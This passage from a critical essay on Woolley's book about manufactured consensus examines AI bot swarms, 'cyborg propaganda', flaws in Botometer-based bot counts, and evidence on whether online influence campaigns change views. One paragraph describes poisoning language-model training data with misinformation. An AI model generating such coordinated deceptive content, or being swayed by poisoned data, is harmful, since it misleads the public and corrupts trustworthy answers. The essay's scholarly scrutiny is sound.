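The anti-Cruz bots were easy to spot because hundreds of them posted the same sentence. Woolley told Democracy Paradox in 2023 that a simple bot posts only messages from a spreadsheet, on a schedule. A bot with artificial intelligence can use what people write to it to produce new messages, and it has some freedom to choose what to do within limits set by its maker. Woolley was not very impressed by such bots at the time. He said they missed sarcasm and humour, and that even ChatGPT left detectable signs.

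His doubts date from ChatGPT's first months, and the more important change since then may be lower costs. In *Puppets or partners?*, Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026) argue that organisers of fake grassroots campaigns used to have to choose between size and secrecy, because large campaigns needed templates and the repeated wording gave them away. A language model can rewrite one message thousands of times for almost nothing, so a campaign can now be large without repeating its wording.

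Generative AI can be used to run groups of fake accounts with less human work. Kunst and colleagues describe a move from simple bots and paid human operators to "autonomous coordinated AI bot swarms". *PromptPasta*, a report by the commercial firm Alethea, describes a real but less sophisticated network of X accounts that used generative AI. During the 2024 American election, the accounts attacked Kamala Harris and supported Trump. Some later criticised Trump's administration and posted erratic remarks about its officials. X suspended at least 70 of the accounts during Alethea's investigation. Alethea could not link the network to any particular actor, and the erratic posts suggest that whoever ran it had limited control over the output.

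Kunst and colleagues are more concerned about what they call "cyborg propaganda", in which real people post AI-written text from their own accounts. An organiser issues one instruction, such as to oppose a tax bill. Software turns it into a different message for each volunteer, imitating that person's usual style, and the volunteer approves and posts it. The organiser can then see which versions did well and adjust the next instruction. Searching for fake accounts doesn't detect this, because every account belongs to a real person.

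The parts of this system already exist. Leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy describe software that profiles political targets and generates content. They also record campaigns against Hong Kong's 2020 protest movement and around Taiwan's 2024 election. The commercial platform LogiVote writes a unique comment for each user to post, and reporters have confirmed that it has clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Other evidence comes from companies' advertising, which Kunst and colleagues treat as a record of what the companies say they can do. None of this evidence shows how much the messages influence the people who read them.

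Cyborg propaganda also makes it harder to say what is false about the popularity. If 5,000 people post in favour of a policy they support, the number of supporters is accurate, and readers' only mistake is to think that these people spoke up independently and in their own words. Kunst and colleagues therefore consider two interpretations. Citizens might be combining their influence, as workers do in a union, to compete with elites whom the algorithms already favour, or they might be lending their names to someone else's hidden plan. Woolley's concept covers coordinated groups of real people, but it fits the second interpretation much better than the first. Which one applies depends partly on how much the volunteers know about who is directing them.

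Language models may become another kind of algorithm that propagandists try to influence. Companies train these models on text from the web, so a large campaign could affect what later models write about a political subject. Kunst and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing 0.001% of a model's medical training text with misinformation made its answers measurably more harmful, while standard tests failed to detect the change. But the researchers put the medical falsehoods directly into the training text, and political posts scattered across the web might have a much smaller effect.

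## Criticism of the book and the evidence on effects

Academic readers have mostly received the book well. In September 2024 the Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR) chose it from nearly 30 books for the Nancy Baym Book Award. The committee wrote that it "significantly revises" Herman and Chomsky's model, praised its cases from around the world and thought it would appeal to readers outside universities. Chomsky also endorsed the book in a blurb on the bookseller Schweitzer's listing. He treats manufacturing consensus as an "outgrowth" of the manufacture of consent that has become a science. Blurbs are promotional, however, and Chomsky doesn't mention a sixth filter in his, so it is unclear whether he accepts Woolley's change to his model.

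Azhar Zeeshan, who reviewed the book for the *South Asia Times*, values the interviews but disagrees with the committee about the writing and the cases. Zeeshan argues that Woolley explains basic concepts such as bots so often that academics may lose patience, and uses enough jargon to put off other readers. Zeeshan also complains that the book makes claims about whole countries without detailed evidence, for example that Turkey's ruling party uses bots against its opponents, that Russia used them to help Trump win in 2016, and that the BJP uses them to spread fake stories in India.

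This objection is stronger for some countries than for others. For India, Woolley's team at least interviewed people who do the work. American investigators and Twitter documented the Russian accounts, so the doubtful part of the claim is that those accounts helped Trump win.

### The question of scale

Park likes the book more than Zeeshan does, but writes that Woolley's decision not to count bots makes it hard for readers to compare these campaigns with genuine political movements. Park adds that data from bot-detection software would have helped to show how far the anecdotes generalise, and finds little in the book about TikTok or generative AI. Woolley argues that the quality of propaganda deserves as much study as its quantity. That is reasonable for a book about propagandists, but "manufactured consensus" is a claim about how many people appear to hold a view, so it matters whether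 a campaign supplied 1% of the posts on a subject or half of them.

Woolley had tried to count bots before, in a 2017 paper with Guilbeault that includes an analysis of about 17 million tweets from 1 to 11 November 2016, around the American election. They collected the tweets by hashtag and ran the accounts through BotOrNot, a program that estimates how likely an account is to be a bot from more than 1,000 features, such as how regularly it posts. They could classify only 157,504 of the roughly 1.8 million users, because the rest had deleted their accounts or closed them to the software. They labelled 15,805 accounts as bots, about 10% of those they classified.

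Woolley and Guilbeault then asked whether the bots had reached influential positions. They built a network of 38,306 users who had retweeted one another, and repeatedly removed the accounts with the fewest connections to find its core. Nearly a third of the bots were in layers where every account had at least ten connections. They also found 204 bots with above-average "betweenness", a measure of how often an account lies on the shortest path between two others. The largest group of connected bots on Trump hashtags had 944 accounts, compared with 264 on Clinton hashtags. Only the Trump group was more tightly knit than a random network of the same size. They took this as a sign of coordination on Trump's side.

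Woolley and Guilbeault called both groups "botnets", but their method shows only that accounts labelled as bots retweeted one another, not that anyone controlled them together. Some of the most influential "bots" weren't bots in any ordinary sense. @TeamTrump, the Trump campaign's own account, was one of the five that people retweeted most, and anyone who retweeted it probably knew whose message they were passing on. Woolley and Guilbeault acknowledge that BotOrNot often mislabels the accounts of organisations, and give @BarackObama as an example.

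The paper also reports an average that can't be right. It describes a network in which 15,904 people retweeted 695 bots, but reports that about two people retweeted each bot on average. If every person retweeted at least one bot, the average must be at least 22.

Even if every account were labelled correctly, a central position in a map of retweets would show only that an account's messages could travel widely. Woolley and Guilbeault mostly keep to this, writing of bots' "capacity" to influence discussion. At the end, however, they raise the possibility that bots were "a key player" in social media's influence on the election in Trump's favour, which a map of retweets cannot support.

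### How reliable bot counts are

Woolley and Guilbeault counted any account that scored above 0.5 on BotOrNot (later renamed Botometer) as a bot. The tool was trained on accounts that people had already labelled, and its scores depend on the mix of bots and humans among them, so 0.5 is not a neutral cut-off. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, point out that this makes the method circular. To choose the right cut-off, researchers need to know roughly what share of accounts are bots, which is what they are trying to find out.

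The problem is worse when bots are a minority. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 accounts are bots, and that a program catches 80% of the bots and wrongly flags 10% of the humans. It will flag 120 bots and 85 humans, so about four in ten of the flagged accounts will be human, even though the program looks fairly accurate.

In April 2018 Gallwitz and Kreil used Botometer to check the Twitter accounts of members of the US Congress. With the same 0.5 cut-off, it classed 47% of them as bots. By May 2019 the figure had fallen to 0.4%, perhaps because someone had added the members to the training data as examples of humans. The tool also missed real bots, including 36% of a list published by *New Scientist*. Woolley and Guilbeault's 10% figure could therefore be too high or too low.

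Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, ran 4,134 accounts through Botometer every day for three months in 2019. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Botometer scored 0.93 at telling American politicians from bots but only 0.76 at telling German politicians from German bots. The American result may be less reassuring for a study of English-language tweets than it looks, because the test took place in the same months in which Gallwitz and Kreil saw Botometer suddenly start classifying members of Congress as human. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also found that an account's score could cross even a cautious cut-off over time.

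Botometer detects some kinds of bot much better than others. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization (2022)*, a survey of the research, describes an independent test in which Botometer was over 90% accurate on most sets of known bots but caught only 2.75% of one type, the "Bursty Bots". A researcher studying a new election doesn't know in advance which types are present.

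Keller and Klinger reported that 9.9% of the Twitter followers of seven German parties were social bots during the 2017 election campaign. Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the analysis in 2019 with the same cut-off and got 51.8%. They then inspected 109 of the flagged accounts by hand, along with others from a second study. Among hundreds of accounts, they found some partial automation but no automated account that posed as a person to manipulate opinion.

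This is serious evidence against studies that count bots by score alone, including the 2017 analysis, but it doesn't show that political bots are imaginary. The anti-Cruz accounts were recognisable without a score, and a human inspector could also miss a bot whose maker adds an occasional human post.

So the data Park asks for would not have settled the question of scale. It would also have measured the wrong thing if Woolley is right that campaigns now depend heavily on real people. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter (2025)* cites research that found little or no correlation between coordinated and automated accounts. It seems more promising to answer Park by counting coordinated accounts and measuring their share of a conversation, although fans and protesters also coordinate.

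### Evidence on effects

Even a good count would not show whether these campaigns change what people think. The most careful study of a real campaign is *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023). The agency was a Russian organisation that ran accounts posing as Americans. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again before the election, and asked afterwards how they had voted. They also collected about 1.2 billion posts from every account these people followed, and used Twitter's list to identify the posts from Russian accounts.

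They estimate that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one Russian post. But 1% of the users in the study accounted for 70% of the exposure, and strong Republicans, who mostly supported Trump already, had about nine times as much exposure as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

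Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's views on eight issues, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or their votes. They estimated that exposure moved the vote 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points against him to 0.78 points in his favour. The study was observational, so other differences between users could have hidden an effect. The researchers also couldn't tell which posts people read, and they studied only Twitter.

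A more important limitation for assessing Woolley's theory is that the study compares people who had Russian posts in their feeds with people who did not. If fake accounts push a topic into the trending list and journalists then report it, both groups will hear about it and the comparison will miss the effect. The study is therefore strong evidence against direct persuasion by fake accounts, but much weaker evidence against indirect influence through algorithms and newsrooms. It also provides no evidence that this indirect influence works.

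An older experiment tested something closer to the bandwagon effect. *Opinion dynamics (2025)*, a review of research on how opinions spread, describes how Mønsted and colleagues used bots in 2017 to control how many different sources exposed Twitter users to a hashtag. The results fit a threshold model, in which people tend to take up a hashtag once enough sources have used it, better than a model in which each exposure has a separate chance of working. This supports Woolley's argument, because it suggests that a group of fake accounts can influence people in a way that one busy account cannot. But repeating a hashtag is a small act, and is weak evidence of anyone's political beliefs.

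The best recent evidence concerns real people with followings. For *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), Chmel, Kim and colleagues recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive-minded creators from August to December 2024. Some participants could earn $20 for each of nine quizzes about the creators' non-political content, which gave them a reason to keep watching. Those who took the quizzes ended up about 0.1 standard deviations further left on policy than people who followed entirely non-political creators, partly because the comparison group became more conservative. The difference is modest but larger than campaigns usually achieve.

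Creators who rarely discussed politics shifted policy views about as much as those who discussed it constantly, so each of their political videos probably had a far larger effect. Participants also rated the less political creators as more trustworthy. This fits what Woolley's interviewees told him about hiring people whom an audience already trusts. But following creators did not make people more likely to vote or protest.

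Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026), in *Foreign influencer operations*, built a working copy of TikTok and had more than 8,500 Americans use it for four minutes. Videos by pro-China influencers made viewers more favourable to China, while videos from Chinese state media made them less favourable. The researchers measured opinions straight afterwards, so the study does not show how long the change lasted. They also found that such videos appear fairly rarely in real TikTok feeds, and that many of the influencers may simply be making videos for profit.

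These experiments support Woolley's view that influencers matter more than bots, and they suggest that the study by Eady and colleagues is not conclusive. For most attitudes, that study could rule out only effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations, and Chmel and colleagues found effects of between 0.1 and 0.2. Neither experiment tested false popularity, though. The creators were real people with real audiences, and viewers may have changed their minds because they liked the person or found the video convincing.

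### Woolley's reply about harm

Woolley thinks researchers who ask whether propaganda changed a vote are asking the wrong question. He told Hendrix that the question is "unanswerable" on social media, because anonymity lets people conceal their activity and the audience splits into too many small groups. He prefers to look at particular groups, such as diaspora communities and journalists in autocracies, where he says "you're going to find an impact right away". Following Kate Starbird, who studies online rumours, he also looks for second-order effects, such as whom a campaign helps to organise.

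The reply works well for harassment. If hundreds of accounts threaten a reporter until she stops posting, they have clearly done harm, whether or not any reader changed their mind. A survey of average voters would miss this harm because journalists are a tiny part of the population. Eady and colleagues also offer some unexpected support for second-order effects. They suggest that the Russian campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had succeeded, thereby damaging trust in elections.

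The reply gives less support to the theory of manufactured consensus itself, which needs evidence that faked support wins real support or attention from ordinary readers. Driving a journalist offline is a different effect, which a campaign could achieve without looking popular to anyone else. Also, if nobody can tell whether bots affected the result of the 2016 election, Woolley's own earlier suggestion that they may have helped Trump is as untestable as the opposite claim.

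Studying only cases where harm is likely is also a problem, because a researcher who starts with journalists who left Twitter after an attack will always find an effect. It would be fairer to choose the journalists in advance, then compare those whom bots attacked with similar colleagues who were not attacked. The claim that propaganda produces apathy needs similar care, because almost no result would show that propaganda had failed if persuasion, anger and indifference all counted as success.

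### The charge of political bias

Jack Baruth's review in the Washington Examiner is by far the most hostile. He sees the book as a defence of people who hold power in politics, business and the media against opponents they find it convenient to call manipulators. He lists its supporters as the Ford Foundation, George Soros's Open Society Foundations, Google and the Anti-Defamation League, and argues that such well-funded groups themselves produce what Herman and Chomsky called flak. He also complains that Woolley spends paragraph after paragraph on the bots among Trump's Twitter followers, but only one sentence on Hillary Clinton's "similar" percentage.

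The funding is worth knowing about, but it doesn't explain the argument very well. Woolley blames propaganda on the advertising business that pays for Google, which he would be unlikely to do if he were writing to please the company. Much of his early evidence about Republican bots also came from Republicans, including Ruffini and Jane. Baruth's complaint about Trump and Clinton is stronger. If the percentages were similar, readers can learn little from them about Trump in particular, and some of the difference between the candidates in the 2017 analysis may be due to software that mistook enthusiastic supporters for bots.

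Baruth also rightly objects to Woolley's statement that the propaganda in the book is "necessarily illiberal, always nefarious". The book's examples include helpful bots, and Baruth quotes Woolley's line, "We need firehoses of our own." If propaganda is nefarious by definition, someone has to decide which automated campaigns count as propaganda, and people will tend to excuse the ones they agree with. A definition based on deception, such as whether the accounts hide who runs them, would be easier to apply fairly.

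Woolley is less sure of himself in interviews than Baruth's portrait suggests. He told Hendrix that he understands people's qualms about researchers who sort good information from bad, and that ratings of news sites can never "escape bias". He thought the hype around disinformation research had been "a little bit overblown", though he also said that some of its critics were lashing out because they had lost an advantage. These remarks are hard to reconcile with a sentence Baruth quotes from the book: "Unrestricted free speech, in practice, is usually explicitly racist, Islamophobic, and antisemitic." Baruth is right to be startled by it, because the word "usually" makes it a claim about frequency.

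### What Woolley would change

According to Baruth, Woolley proposes two changes that would restrict speech. One would amend Section 230, the American law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, to make social media companies liable for racist content. The other would make WhatsApp and similar apps remove end-to-end encryption selectively, protecting approved activists abroad while exposing dissidents in the West. Baruth paraphrases both proposals without quoting them, and his account of the second is so unflattering that it needs checking against the book.

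Woolley's other statements suggest a milder position, but they don't settle the matter. He told Democracy Paradox that social media needs "reasonable laws and regulations" and that the United States should catch up with the European Union. He didn't mention Section 230 or encryption. He said he wanted a safer internet that allows free speech "whenever possible", which leaves room for unspecified limits. The 2024 study of messaging apps that he worked on recommended keeping encryption intact. Either Baruth misread the proposal or Woolley's view changed within about a year.

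In the same interview, Woolley put more emphasis on building new platforms. He argued that companies are trying to retrofit sites designed to hold people's attention and sell advertisements, and that it would be better to start again with democracy and human rights in mind. He gave the example of New Public, a group led by the internet activist Eli Pariser. The idea follows from his view that the design of existing platforms is the problem, but he didn't explain how a new platform would attract enough users to compete, or how it would keep propagandists from following them.

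He also wants governments to teach media literacy, as Finland and New Zealand do, and to offer it in the languages and settings of different communities. But in 2017 Woolley and Guilbeault criticised an American industry code for treating bots as the individual user's responsibility, because research had found people "inherently and incurably poor" at spotting them. Lessons in recognising fake accounts are therefore unlikely to achieve much. It may be more useful to teach people that a trending topic is weak evidence of what the public thinks, since they can remember this without having to identify bots.
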